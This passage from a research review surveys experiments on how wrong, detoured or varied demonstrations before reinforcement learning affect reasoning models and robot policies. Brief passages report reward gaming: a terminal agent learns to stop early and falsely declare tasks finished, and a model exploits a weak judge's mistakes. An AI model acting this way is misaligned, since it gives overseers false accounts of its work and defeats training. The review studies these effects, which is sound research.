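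The model learned mainly layout from the eight traces. The marking program accepted an answer only in an exact format, and without SFT the model wrote poorly formatted traces. Given 32 attempts per problem, the model without SFT solved 80.1% of the problems at least once, so it already had much of the ability. This probably explains why a bare format was enough here but not for Llama on Countdown. The small model could do the arithmetic in GSM8K once it formatted its answers properly, whereas Llama lacked a habit of searching and couldn't learn one from an empty trace.

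### How much sound reasoning surrounds the error

Wrong demonstrations sometimes do little harm even before RL. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, then separated the 22,222 correct solutions from the 25,778 wrong ones. Models trained on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on the correct ones. One of them, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved by 21.5 points on the same problems whose wrong solutions it was trained on, so it can't just have memorised the answers. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because difficult problems produce more wrong solutions, and practice on them may have offset some of the harm.

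Including wrong solutions can also be better than leaving them out. When Yu and colleagues had only 512 correct solutions, adding five times as many wrong ones raised average accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared 1,000 unfiltered traces with the 421 that had correct answers. The unfiltered set led to 50.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, against 43.3% for the filtered set, a difference of two problems out of 30. The unfiltered set was also more than twice as large, and filtering had removed mostly long attempts at hard problems. These results are a good reason to be careful about discarding data, but they don't show that a wrong solution is as good as a correct one to the same problem.

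Other experiments found that wrong demonstrations caused large drops in accuracy. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), making half of the demonstrations wrong lowered accuracy after SFT by 12.0 points for short traces and 12.8 points for traces written by a larger model. Misra and colleagues saw a drop of about 30 points before RL.

The length of the demonstrations may explain some of this disagreement. The solutions in Yu and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,337 tokens, and a competent model can reason soundly for most of that length and still make a mistake. *Shape of Thought* (2025) gives this partial soundness as one reason why wrong traces from a stronger model can teach better than human-written solutions. Its other reason is that the traces resemble the student model's own output, and rewording the human solutions to sound more like a model did improve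 results. A GSM8K solution may contain only two or three equations, so if a program corrupts the first one and carries the error forward, little sound reasoning is left to imitate.

### Answers to a different question

A demonstration whose reasoning is entirely sound can also be useless if it is paired with the wrong prompt. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of eight kinds of puzzle, provides evidence of this.

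The researchers first tested ordinary wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each puzzle with RL, collected its attempts at new problems, and separated the correct ones from the wrong ones. They then trained the original model on one set or the other and ran RL again. Compared with RL alone, wrong demonstrations changed the final score in the same direction as correct ones on every task where they could compare the two, except a logic puzzle called Self Reference. On Countdown, a larger model finished at 37.5% with one kind of demonstration and 40.5% with the other.

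Agreement in direction is a weaker result than equal scores. The conditions also differed in more than correctness. On Countdown, outputs averaged 625 tokens in the correct condition and 221 in the wrong one. Sudoku had no correct condition because the model never solved a puzzle.

In another experiment, Cai and colleagues shuffled their best demonstrations so that each question came with the reasoning and answer for another. RL then barely worked. On Countdown and Arc-1D, a puzzle about finding the rule that transforms a row of coloured cells, the models earned negligible reward and stopped improving after 60 to 80 updates. In one Countdown output, the reasoning reaches 933 and includes a claim that this matches the problem, but the final answer is an expression that equals −1,377.

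*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found something similar within individual traces. Deleting steps, changing their order or replacing them with steps from correct solutions to other problems lowered accuracy after SFT far more than putting errors inside the steps did.

The SFT formula explains this result. If the demonstration has nothing to do with the prompt, the best way to predict its tokens is to ignore the prompt. A model that has learned to do this almost never solves the problem, so RL has no successes to build on. Even the three-line traces with random sums avoid this fault, because they copy the two numbers from the question before getting the sum wrong.

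### Deliberate detours

Cai and colleagues also wrote demonstrations that take a wrong turn on purpose, notice it, and recover. One of their Countdown examples, with a target of 124, goes like this:

1. Compute 47 − 27 = 20.
2. Compute 20 × 10 = 200.
3. Compute 200 − 47 = 153. Observe that 153 isn't the target, and go back to the result of step 2.
4. Compute 200 − 76 = 124, which is the target.
5. Give the answer, 10 × (47 − 27) − 76.

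The perfect version of a demonstration leaves out detours. For Countdown and Sudoku, a program searched for the solution, and the researchers chose how many of its failed branches to include as detours. The low, medium and high versions have one, two and three detours for Arc-1D and Countdown, and one, five and ten for Sudoku. The researchers trained three models on each version and then ran RL.

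| Task and model | No detours | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D, Qwen 3B | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Arc-1D, Qwen 7B | 94.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Arc-1D, Llama 3B | 91.5% | 85.3% | 87.2% | 82.6% |
| Countdown, Qwen 3B | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Countdown, Qwen 7B | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Countdown, Llama 3B | 37.6% | 63.0% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku, Qwen 3B | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |
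| Sudoku, Qwen 7B | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |
| Sudoku, Llama 3B | 9.6% | 23.4% | 25.2% | 26.9% |

Adding one detour to each Countdown demonstration raised all three models' scores by at least 20 points. Five detours at least doubled the Sudoku scores, but detours only hurt performance on Arc-1D.

A simple calculation shows why recovery might matter more on hard tasks. Suppose a puzzle requires *n* correct choices in a row, and the model makes each one correctly with probability *q*. Without backtracking, it succeeds with probability *q<sup>n</sup>*. If it can notice one mistake and choose again with the same chance of being right, each of the *n* places where that mistake could occur adds (1 − *q*)*q<sup>n</sup>*:

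$$P(\text{success}) = q^n + n(1-q)\,q^n$$

With four choices and *q* = 0.5, one recovery triples the success rate from 6% to 19%. With *q* = 0.98, it only raises the rate from 92% to almost 100%. But SFT makes the wrong turn more likely as well as the recovery. A model trained on demonstrations with exactly one detour each may learn to take a detour every time, even when it could go straight to the answer. On an easy task, a few failed recoveries are enough to outweigh the benefit.

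The results don't fit neatly with the rule that harder tasks need more detours. The rule is based on three tasks, and Qwen 3B could hardly do two of them before training, solving 0.4% of the Countdown puzzles and 1.8% of Arc-1D. Its Sudoku scores jump from 0 to 28.9% and back to 0, which looks more like unstable training than a smooth effect of detours. The larger Qwen model also did worse on Countdown than the smaller one at every setting.

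Length is another possible explanation. On Countdown, outputs averaged 109 tokens without detours and 796 with one detour, and more text leaves more room to search. But length alone can't explain the scores, since outputs with three detours averaged 745 tokens and that condition scored lower than the one with none. The placeholder traces in the experiment by Gandhi and colleagues also gave Llama more room to write and didn't help.

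The perfect Countdown demonstrations may have been harmful. With RL and no SFT, Qwen 3B reached 47.9%, nine points more than it did after SFT on perfect solutions. A demonstration without detours contains only guesses that happened to be right, so it doesn't show how to continue after a wrong one.

Cai and colleagues repeated the Countdown experiment on a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, and one detour was again the best setting, at 47.6% against 35.2% with none. On the MATH test, one detour raised a very small model's accuracy from 20.8% to 25.7%. But the MATH comparison is flawed, because a much stronger model rewrote the solutions to add the detours, while the solutions without detours kept their original wording. *Shape of Thought* found that rewording human solutions can help by itself, so a fair test would also have the stronger model rewrite the solutions without adding detours.

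### Is a detour a flaw?

The Countdown trace above wastes a step, but it is a good demonstration of how to search. Every sum is correct, 153 isn't the target, and step 2 is a sensible place to go back to. The only real flaw in the search is that the wrong turn uses 47 a second time, which breaks the rules unless the puzzle supplied two 47s.

The perfect trace shows only the choices that worked and leaves out the failed branches that the program explored to find them. The student will have to explore failed branches too, and the trace doesn't show it how to recover from a wrong choice.

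A detour with a recovery is better described as a correct demonstration of search than as a flawed demonstration of a solution. Cai and colleagues' results are good evidence for showing recovery on hard problems, but weak evidence for including mistakes for their own sake. A demonstration can't show recovery without a wrong turn to recover from. Training on the recovery while excluding the wrong turn from the SFT loss would test whether the model also has to be trained to make the mistake.

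Some researchers already write such detours into demonstrations deliberately. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), the base model rarely restarted its reasoning when it got lost, so the researchers had GPT-4o add a few confused steps and then a restart to good demonstrations. They used the edited demonstrations for SFT.

### When the feedback is unreliable too

In the experiments so far, RL could rely on a program to identify the right answer. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied what happens when nobody can check the work properly. They used a small model to represent a supervisor who lacks the skill to judge the task well. The small model wrote demonstrations for a larger one, and a second copy of the small model, trained as a judge, chose between pairs of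 the larger model's answers.

After SFT on the unreliable demonstrations, the larger model was more accurate than its supervisor in all four settings, which covered mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. It was still much less accurate than the same model trained on correct demonstrations, because it had learned some of the supervisor's mistakes.

Ye and colleagues then tried to fix those mistakes with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of the model's answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. When the choices between answers were unreliable, DPO added little or nothing. On GSM8K, accuracy was 35.9% after one round and 34.1% after four.

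When the judge instead always picked the better answer, DPO improved the model, even though it had started from the same unreliable demonstrations. Whether training could repair the damage therefore depended on the quality of the feedback. The incorrect demonstrations still did some harm, because DPO worked better when the researchers removed them first.

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the penalty for leaving the starting policy. Under a weak penalty, the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. A strong penalty prevents this, but it also keeps the model close to an error-filled starting policy. Another likely problem is that the judge and the demonstration writer were versions of the same small model. They probably shared blind spots, so the judge would have missed many of the errors that SFT had taught.

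They instead used the judge's choices to improve the demonstrations. Two models each train on half of the data and propose new answers for the other half. If the judge prefers a new answer, it replaces the old demonstration, up to 15% of the dataset per round. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on the improved set. On GSM8K, this reached 38.5% after three rounds, compared with 34.6% for DPO. The results were similar when the demonstrations were answers that people had written in one to two minutes. One person had described a random forest, a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature, and the procedure replaced this with a correct explanation.

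Misra and colleagues used the same benchmark and got nearly complete recovery from worse demonstrations. But they also used a different model and training method, and DPO is not the same as RL on scored attempts, so the comparison doesn't prove that the reward made the difference. Ye and colleagues' test with a perfect judge still makes the reward the most plausible explanation.

Good demonstrations also seem to matter more when rewards are poor. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) ran RL on a Llama model with noisy rewards, very little data, or rewards for matching the model's own most common answer. The model learned substantially only after SFT on explicit reasoning traces, and SFT on answers alone wasn't enough.

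### Robots, drones and the cost of staying close

Robotics researchers have dealt with imperfect demonstrations for much longer, since a human pilot or a simple controller rarely performs a task optimally. In *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations*, Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained simulated machines by imitation and then by RL, with penalties of different strengths for departing from the imitated policy. The table gives the results for a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged hopping robot, and a drone holding a set orientation. Higher scores are better throughout.

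| Strength of penalty | Arm (return) | Hopper (return) | Drone (success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | −42.7 | 1,673 | 17% |
| 1 | −41.6 | 2,619 | 16% |
| 0.1 | −10.4 | 2,642 | 23% |
| 0.01 | −2.9 | 2,047 | 36% |
| 0.001 | −3.0 | 1,626 | 38% |

With a strong penalty, RL hardly improved the arm or the drone at all. With a very weak one, the hopper lost everything that RL had gained. Gong and colleagues also prove that the penalised policy's average reward can't differ from the imitated policy's by more than

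$$\max_s |r(s)|\,\sqrt{2H D}$$

where *r* is the reward, *H* is the number of steps in the task and *D* is the KL divergence between the policies. The limit has an effect only when *D* is below 2/*H*, or 0.02 for a task of 100 steps, and the smallest divergence they measured after RL was 0.06. The experiments are therefore more convincing than the theorem.

Their solution resembles the one for unreliable supervisors. After RL, the improved policy generates new demonstrations, the better of these replace the old ones, and training starts again from imitation. A second round raised the drone's success rate from 38% to 54%. Restarting from the new demonstrations also worked better than continuing to train the improved policy. Even without a penalty, policies that imitated the later demonstrations did better after RL, so weak demonstrations can hold back learning on their own. But the drone's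 second set of demonstrations was more than twice as large as its first, so quality was not the only thing that changed.

Poor demonstrations can still be very useful at the start of training. In *Hybrid Policy Optimization from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) rewarded simulated walking robots only when they had covered a certain distance. RL alone learned nothing useful in any of the four tasks, because the robots almost never earned a reward by chance. A few demonstrations from a half-trained policy were enough to get learning started.

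Imperfect demonstrations help only while the demonstrator is better than the learner. Later in training, the same demonstrations held the learner back, and a method that kept rewarding resemblance to the demonstrator never got past the demonstrator's level. Yang and colleagues used a guide policy that imitates the demonstrator at first and the learner's own better attempts later, and they gradually reduced its influence. Their method came close to the performance of a policy trained with much more detailed rewards.

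In the language-model experiments where RL repaired bad demonstrations, the model was fairly free to move away from them. Cai and colleagues used no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, while Gandhi and colleagues used a small one, as did Misra and colleagues. A developer who relies on a strong penalty, perhaps because the reward is easy to exploit, shouldn't expect the same recovery.

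### Which flaws RL can absorb

A wrong final answer is the least harmful flaw in a demonstration, provided that the reasoning still addresses the question, the reward reliably marks the answer as wrong, and training can still change the model's behavior. Even then, wrong demonstrations are usually harmless rather than beneficial. Where they appeared to beat correct ones, they also differed in number, length, difficulty or style, or the result came from a single small comparison.

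Detours are useful on tasks where the model will often go wrong and can tell when it has. They need to include the recovery from the mistake, and too many can be as bad as none. On tasks that the model can learn to solve directly, detours do slight harm.

Flaws that the reward can't detect are a concern, as when the supervisor who wrote the demonstrations also judges the results. A reward that covers only the answer also misses unsafe reasoning before a polite refusal. Mismatched questions and answers are dangerous because the model no longer produces any successes to reward, even though the reward detects its failures. Removing mismatched demonstrations and errors that the reward would miss is therefore a better use of a developer's effort than removing every wrong answer.

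## Experiments on how varied the demonstrations are

A wrong or roundabout solution usually differs from the standard one, so adding flawed demonstrations to a dataset tends to make it more varied. If this variety is what helps RL, developers could get the same benefit from correct solutions that reach the answer in different ways. Zhang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this, choosing varied and similar sets of solutions from the same pool.

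### Measuring how far apart two solutions are

Zhang and colleagues call the sequence of reasoning steps in a solution its route. Two correct solutions may follow the same route in different words, or they may have little in common except the answer. To compare routes across millions of solutions cheaply, a program with fixed rules turns each solution into a list of numbers called a fingerprint:

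1. It cuts the reasoning trace into steps at blank lines, sentence ends and words that signal a turn in the argument.
2. It gives each step a type. One version has ten types, including setup, computation, verification, exploration and backtracking.
3. It arranges the steps as a tree. An ordinary step continues from the last one, an exploration step opens a branch, and a backtracking step returns to an earlier point.
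4. It records how often each type occurs, which types follow which, and the shape of the tree. For the puzzles in the main experiment, this takes 1,373 numbers.

A solution that sets up the problem, computes and concludes has a very different fingerprint from one that explores, backtracks, computes and checks. But the rules are based mostly on the wording of the trace, so two solutions that use the same method can sometimes have different fingerprints because they are phrased differently.

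The program picks the varied set by grouping the fingerprints into clusters and giving each cluster a share of the budget proportional to its size. Within each cluster, it repeatedly adds the solution farthest from those already chosen. The similar set consists of the solutions closest to the pool's average. In one pair of sets with 50,000 solutions each, solutions to the same problem were about 2.3 times farther apart in the varied set. Both sets had about the same number of reasoning patterns per problem, so they differed mainly in how the solutions combined those patterns.

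### The same pool and the same RL

The main experiment used RLVE, a collection of puzzle generators, each with a program that checks answers. For each training set, Zhang and colleagues selected 50,000 correct solutions from 64 kinds of puzzle. They trained OLMo3-7B for one epoch on each set, then ran the same 75 steps of GRPO on all 384 kinds.

On the kinds of puzzle left out of SFT, the model trained on varied solutions had a pass@8 16.9 points higher than the model trained on similar ones. Both models had trained on those kinds of puzzle during RL, so RL did not erase the difference that SFT had made. With eight attempts at each question, the varied model solved about 2,300 questions and the similar model about 1,220. The varied model solved 1,133 that the similar model missed, and missed 53 that the similar model solved. It also did better on puzzles harder than any in SFT or RL.

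A gap this large is unlikely to come from luck in sampling answers, but each model was trained only once. The two sets may also differ in other ways. The program picks from the whole pool, so the varied set could cover more kinds of puzzle or a wider range of difficulty. Both sets have the same number of solutions, but one may contain more text.

A test on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, rules out one of these explanations because the game has only one kind of puzzle. Both sets of demonstrations again came from a single pool of correct solutions. After RL, the model trained on varied solutions solved 53.6% of new boards within 64 attempts, compared with 31.4% for the model trained on similar solutions.

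Another possible explanation is that the varied sets have better teachers. A set with solutions from many models will probably be varied, but some of those models may also write better explanations. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the selection on a pool written entirely by Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. The varied set still led to better results after RL at all three dataset sizes, by 3.39 to 6.17 points of average pass@8 on ten mathematics competitions.

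Other experiments varied the number of teachers. In one, every problem had twelve solutions. A 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 35.2% of a set of puzzles within 64 attempts when twelve teachers had written the solutions, and 28.0% when one teacher had written them all. With RL and no SFT, it solved 12.8%. More teachers were not always better, though. In one series of mathematics tests, average accuracy was 30% with two teachers and 21% with five.

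### How much a developer would gain

The practical benefit is smaller than these gaps suggest, because no developer would deliberately choose the most similar solutions available. Zhang and colleagues also compared their varied selection with random selection and several other methods on three public collections of reasoning traces. Varied selection gave a higher average score after RL in every comparison, but the relative gains were only 1.2% to 10.8%, which would be 0.6 to 5.4 points on a score of 50%. Even a small gain could be worthwhile, because the selection takes little compute. For a collection of two million solutions, it took about three hours on one ordinary server, whereas the methods that ran a language model over every solution needed 64 to 232 hours of GPU time.

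On the same collections, the model trained on the varied set did better than the one trained on the similar set on every mathematics test, but slightly worse on one test of instruction-following. On one collection, it solved 1.75% of Enigmata puzzles within four attempts, against 6.00% for the model trained on the similar set. These comparisons come from only 8 or 16 steps into RL, so they mostly show which model had the better start. The puzzle experiments also used fairly short RL. Zheng and colleagues found that very long RL led to similar final performance from different SFT stages, so some of the advantage might disappear with more training.

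### Mixed groups before RL

Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied demonstrations help because they enable the model to reach a correct answer on more problems, which gives GRPO more groups that mix correct and incorrect answers. To check this, they had two OLMo3-7B models answer each of the same 64 mathematics prompts eight times. One model had undergone SFT on 100,000 varied solutions, and the other on 100,000 similar ones.

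As the theory predicts, the varied model gave a mix of right and wrong answers on more of the prompts than the similar model did (54.7% compared with 46.9%), although its average accuracy was slightly lower. The original model, before SFT, gave such a mix on 51.6%.

These results correspond to 35, 30 and 33 of the 64 prompts. A difference of five prompts could easily be due to chance. If the differences are real, the similar solutions reduced the number of mixed groups slightly more than the varied ones increased it, so avoiding uniform data may matter as much as seeking variety.

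The two models from the main puzzle experiment showed the same pattern before RL. The varied model had more mixed groups and fewer complete failures. This makes the explanation more plausible, but it doesn't establish that the extra mixed groups caused the later gains. Zhang and colleagues propose giving both models the same number of mixed groups during RL to see whether the advantage remains, but they have not yet done this.

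### Rewriting the steps or only the words

Selection can only find variety that a pool already contains. In *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) created new variety by rewriting correct solutions. For example, if a problem asks how many pens are in four boxes that each hold three red and five blue ones, a solution that computes 4 × (3 + 5) could be rewritten to compute 4 × 3 + 4 × 5. Their method converts a solution into a formula, applies a rule of algebra or logic, and checks that the result is equivalent. A language model then writes the new formula out as an ordinary solution.

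They compared this with two other ways of producing extra solutions. In one, a stronger model paraphrased the originals. In the other, the model being trained sampled its own solutions and kept those with correct answers. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the school-level word problems, after SFT and then after RL.

| Demonstrations | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 55.9% → 76.9% | 63.6% → 83.0% | 62.1% → 72.5% |
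| Model's own correct solutions | 55.7% → 74.4% | 67.6% → 80.7% | 66.4% → 71.9% |
| Paraphrases | 62.3% → 74.5% | 75.3% → 82.9% | 72.2% → 75.2% |
| Rewritten steps | 61.7% → 77.0% | 73.4% → 83.1% | 67.8% → 76.4% |

Paraphrases led to the best score after SFT on all three models, but rewritten steps led to the best score after RL. Rewritten steps also led to the best scores for all three models on FOLIO, a test of formal logic. The comparison with paraphrases is useful because both datasets were about the same size and contained mostly correct solutions.

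But the margins are often tiny. On the two Qwen models, rewritten steps beat the original solutions by less than 0.1 points on GSM8K, or about one problem. Liu and colleagues also report 75.1% elsewhere for what appears to be the same set-up that reached 77.0% here. This 1.9-point gap is larger than the winning margin in five of their six comparisons.

More rewriting helped only up to a point. On the smallest model, a limit of five solutions per problem gave better results than three, ten or twenty, and applying several rules in a row made the solutions worse. These rewrites probably add less variety than a new way of solving the problem would, since they mostly change the order and grouping of the same arithmetic.

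### Different strategies

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Primitive Initialization Is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, varied the strategies used in the demonstrations. In their method, called Tailor, a teacher model reads the student's failed attempts and writes instructions for avoiding or correcting such failures. It then writes new demonstrations, each following one of 25 sets of instructions.

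On arithmetic problems, Yao and colleagues increased the number of instruction sets from 4 to 25 while keeping the number of demonstrations at 8,000, and accuracy after RL rose. The teacher solved only about a quarter of these problems, but the researchers removed its wrong answers, so the improvement didn't depend on them. On logic puzzles, they kept the roughly 5% of demonstrations with wrong answers because they considered these rare and still useful to learn from.

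They also trained models on solutions that a program wrote from a fixed template. Every solution was correct, yet these models did poorly on both tasks after RL. Cai and colleagues similarly found that models trained on perfect Countdown solutions performed poorly. In both cases, the perfect solutions were also uniform and mechanical, so their correctness may not have been the problem.

Adding randomness to the demonstrations worked less well than using different strategies. Moderately raising the teacher's sampling temperature tended to help, but at 1.6 the demonstrations became so bad that the student's accuracy after RL was close to zero. Some of the less successful models also had high entropy during RL, which Yao and colleagues suspect came from varying individual words. The full method usually did best, although a simpler set of four reasoning habits was slightly better for the smallest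 model on some of the arithmetic problems.

### Different skills

Demonstrations for models that operate a computer by typing commands can also vary in which skills they teach. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on two sets of about 13,600 demonstrations. The narrow set mostly showed how to find and edit files. It contained almost no examples of running Python programs, testing code or installing software, all of which the diverse set included.

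The two models scored about the same after SFT, but the one trained on diverse demonstrations was clearly better after the same RL. Even the model trained on a narrow set did much better than one trained with RL and no SFT.

This is evidence for covering more skills, which is different from showing several ways to solve each problem. If a test requires installing software and the narrow demonstrations never show how, that missing skill could explain the gap even if variety has no general benefit.

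Yao and colleagues also found that SFT on more varied demonstrations could make RL less vulnerable to a bad reward. They gave models partial credit for passing some of a task's checks. The model first trained on the narrow set learned to stop early and declare the task finished, so its training reward rose while its performance on other tests fell. Performance on those tests improved when the model started from the diverse set. But the diverse set in this experiment was nearly six times larger, so the extra training may explain the difference.

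### Keeping actions that the data happened to miss

Even a demonstrator with a wide range of behaviour may show only part of it in a small dataset. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, studied this problem for robots. They say that a policy *π* covers the demonstrator's policy *π<sub>β</sub>* if, for every situation *s* and action *a*,

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\geq\; \gamma\,\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$$

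for some *γ* above zero. If *γ* is 0.1, the robot may need ten times as many attempts as the demonstrator to try a particular action. Under ordinary imitation, an action that never appears in the data gets a probability of zero.

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that imitating demonstrations that lack a necessary action can make good RL impossible. The robot never tries that action, however much it practices with the imitated policy. In their worst case, coming within 0.001 of the demonstrator's average reward takes at least 50 demonstrations. With fewer, at least half of all datasets lack a necessary action.

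They solve this by training the policy on what the demonstrator might plausibly do, given the data. Suppose a robot can grip a cup in four ways and all three demonstrations use the first. Ordinary imitation gives that grip a probability of 100%. If we assume beforehand that every mix of grips is equally likely, Bayes' rule gives it (3 + 1)/(3 + 4), or 57%, and each of the others 14%. After 300 demonstrations of the same grip, its probability would be 99%. The policy therefore varies its actions more where there are few demonstrations and imitates closely where there are many.

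In simulations and on real robots, this improved RL results without making the policy worse before RL. The demonstrations didn't change, so the benefit came from spreading probability more sensibly.

The same formula would fail badly for language. With 100,000 possible tokens instead of four grips, a token demonstrated three times would get a probability of 0.004%, and nearly all the rest would go to nonsensical tokens. A language model needs a better guide to which alternatives are sensible. Varied correct demonstrations and the model's own probabilities before SFT can both serve as guides, which is a reason to combine variety with light SFT.

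### What remains of the case for flaws

These experiments suggest that variety, more than error, explains why some unpolished datasets prepare models well. Variety still helped after developers had filtered out wrong answers in the main puzzle experiment, the selection from a single teacher, and the Tailor arithmetic problems. Wrong solutions may be useful mainly when correct ones are scarce, which would fit Yu and colleagues' finding that adding wrong solutions helped less as the number of correct ones grew.

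The case against detours is much weaker, because many of these correct solutions contain them. Zhang and colleagues' fingerprint includes backtracking and abandoned approaches among the features that distinguish solutions. Yao and colleagues instruct the teacher to show how to notice and correct a mistake. Some of the benefit of variety could therefore come from demonstrations of recovery.

None of these experiments compares correct and incorrect demonstrations that are equally varied. Researchers could use the fingerprint to run such a test. They would choose correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, match the two sets for length and spread, and run the same SFT and RL on both. If the incorrect set did no better, there would be little reason to include errors except to avoid the work of removing them.

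The experiments cover puzzles, mathematics, computer tasks and robots, but not safety training. Filtering the traces that Kim and colleagues used could still leave several safe ways of thinking through the same request, such as considering who might be harmed, what the person probably wants, or which part of the request is acceptable. No one has yet tested whether the filtered traces would prepare a model for RL as well as the unfiltered ones.

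## Measurements of how far RL moves beyond its starting policy

The choice of demonstrations matters most if RL mainly selects among behaviors the model already produces. If RL also builds new abilities, it could make up for a poor starting policy. To find out which, researchers test a model on the same problems before and after RL, allowing hundreds or thousands of attempts at each.

### Reading a pass@k curve

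The usual method plots pass@k for the starting model and the trained model. Suppose a test has ten problems, and RL changes the chance of success per attempt like this:

| Problems | Starting model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Five easy ones | 40% | 90% |
| Two hard ones | 2% | 20% |
| Two other hard ones | 2% | 0% |
| One impossible one | 0% | 0% |

The average pass@k is then:

| Attempts (*k*) | Starting model | After RL |
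|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8% | 49.0% |
| 8 | 55.1% | 66.6% |
| 64 | 79.0% | 70.0% |
| 256 | 89.8% | 70.0% |

The curves cross at 35 attempts, which shows that after RL the model can no longer solve some problems it once could. On a single attempt, though, it still gets more than twice as many right answers as the starting model. The curves also show only totals, so a model that lost three problems and gained a new one would level off at the same 70%.

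A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, so a score of zero doesn't mean that success is impossible. These studies therefore measure what a model can reach in a given number of attempts.

### Evidence that RL mostly selects

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released RL models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The RL models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL counterpart.

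They also ran RL themselves and observed the narrowing. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Sampling 32 attempts per prompt instead of eight helped only slightly. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy gave similar pass@1 but much lower pass@128. This is surprising because, in theory, the best policy under such a penalty keeps the starting policy's ratio of probabilities between equally good answers.

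In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted the problems that only the starting model could solve and those that only the trained model could solve. They allowed most models in the table between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark. They allowed OLMo 2 256 attempts and tested it only on mathematics.

| RL model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
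|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, second version | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 reasoning plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Testing the same model twice would also produce some gains and losses by chance, in roughly equal numbers, so chance could easily explain the result for Phi-4 but not the result for ProRL.

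The losses are few compared with the problems that stayed solvable, many of which RL made much easier. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, while its starting model answered 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both reached 100%.

If RL mostly selects among abilities the model already has, new ones must come from elsewhere, and outside demonstrations can supply them. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with SFT and, separately, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved more problems with one attempt at each (41% versus 36%), but the SFT model solved more with 256 attempts (67% versus 55%). The SFT model solved 28 problems that the starting model had not and failed 18 that it had solved, while the corresponding counts for the DAPO model were 12 and 34.

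Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, found the same pattern when they compared a base model, the model after SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the SFT model after further RL. Each made 640 attempts at 60 AIME problems. SFT raised pass@k well above the base model's. RL then improved single-attempt accuracy but not pass@k, and it left more problems unsolved than SFT had.

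SFT and RL each left the model unable to solve some problems that the base model could. Deng and colleagues also counted the fewest tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 95% at each step. This number was higher than the base model's for every SFT model they tested, but not for the RL model.

SFT reduced entropy in some of the earlier experiments, but those trained repeatedly on a small dataset, whereas these models learned from large collections of solutions. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts.

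### Evidence that RL can build new abilities

The main early challenge to this view was prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). Nvidia researchers argued in 2025 that long RL training can enable a model to solve problems that the starting model fails even when sampled many times. ProRL penalizes the model for moving away from a reference policy, and periodically resets that reference to the current policy so that the model keeps exploring. Huang and colleagues later gave theoretical support for these resets.

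The counts by Wu and colleagues agree with part of this. ProRL solved 48 problems that its starting model did not, 39 of them outside mathematics, and on three kinds of puzzle it kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. It also failed on 175 problems that the starting model solved. The two papers share four authors, and their findings are compatible because long RL can add new successes while losing more old ones.

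Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide stronger evidence in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They first trained a small model from scratch to apply the known rules of an artificial language one at a time. One such rule contracts "dff" to "b". During RL, the model had to contract a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens, and it was rewarded only if it wrote its steps in the right format and ended with the right symbol. Applying one rule at a time took too many tokens on the harder problems, so the model needed shortcuts that combined several rules.

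With 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 14 of 80 new problems and none of the 32 hardest. After RL, it reliably solved even the hardest kinds within 16 attempts. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check that the model's shortcuts were valid combinations of rules. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" to "a", going straight from "bae" to "a" is valid because "bae" becomes "bc", which becomes "a".

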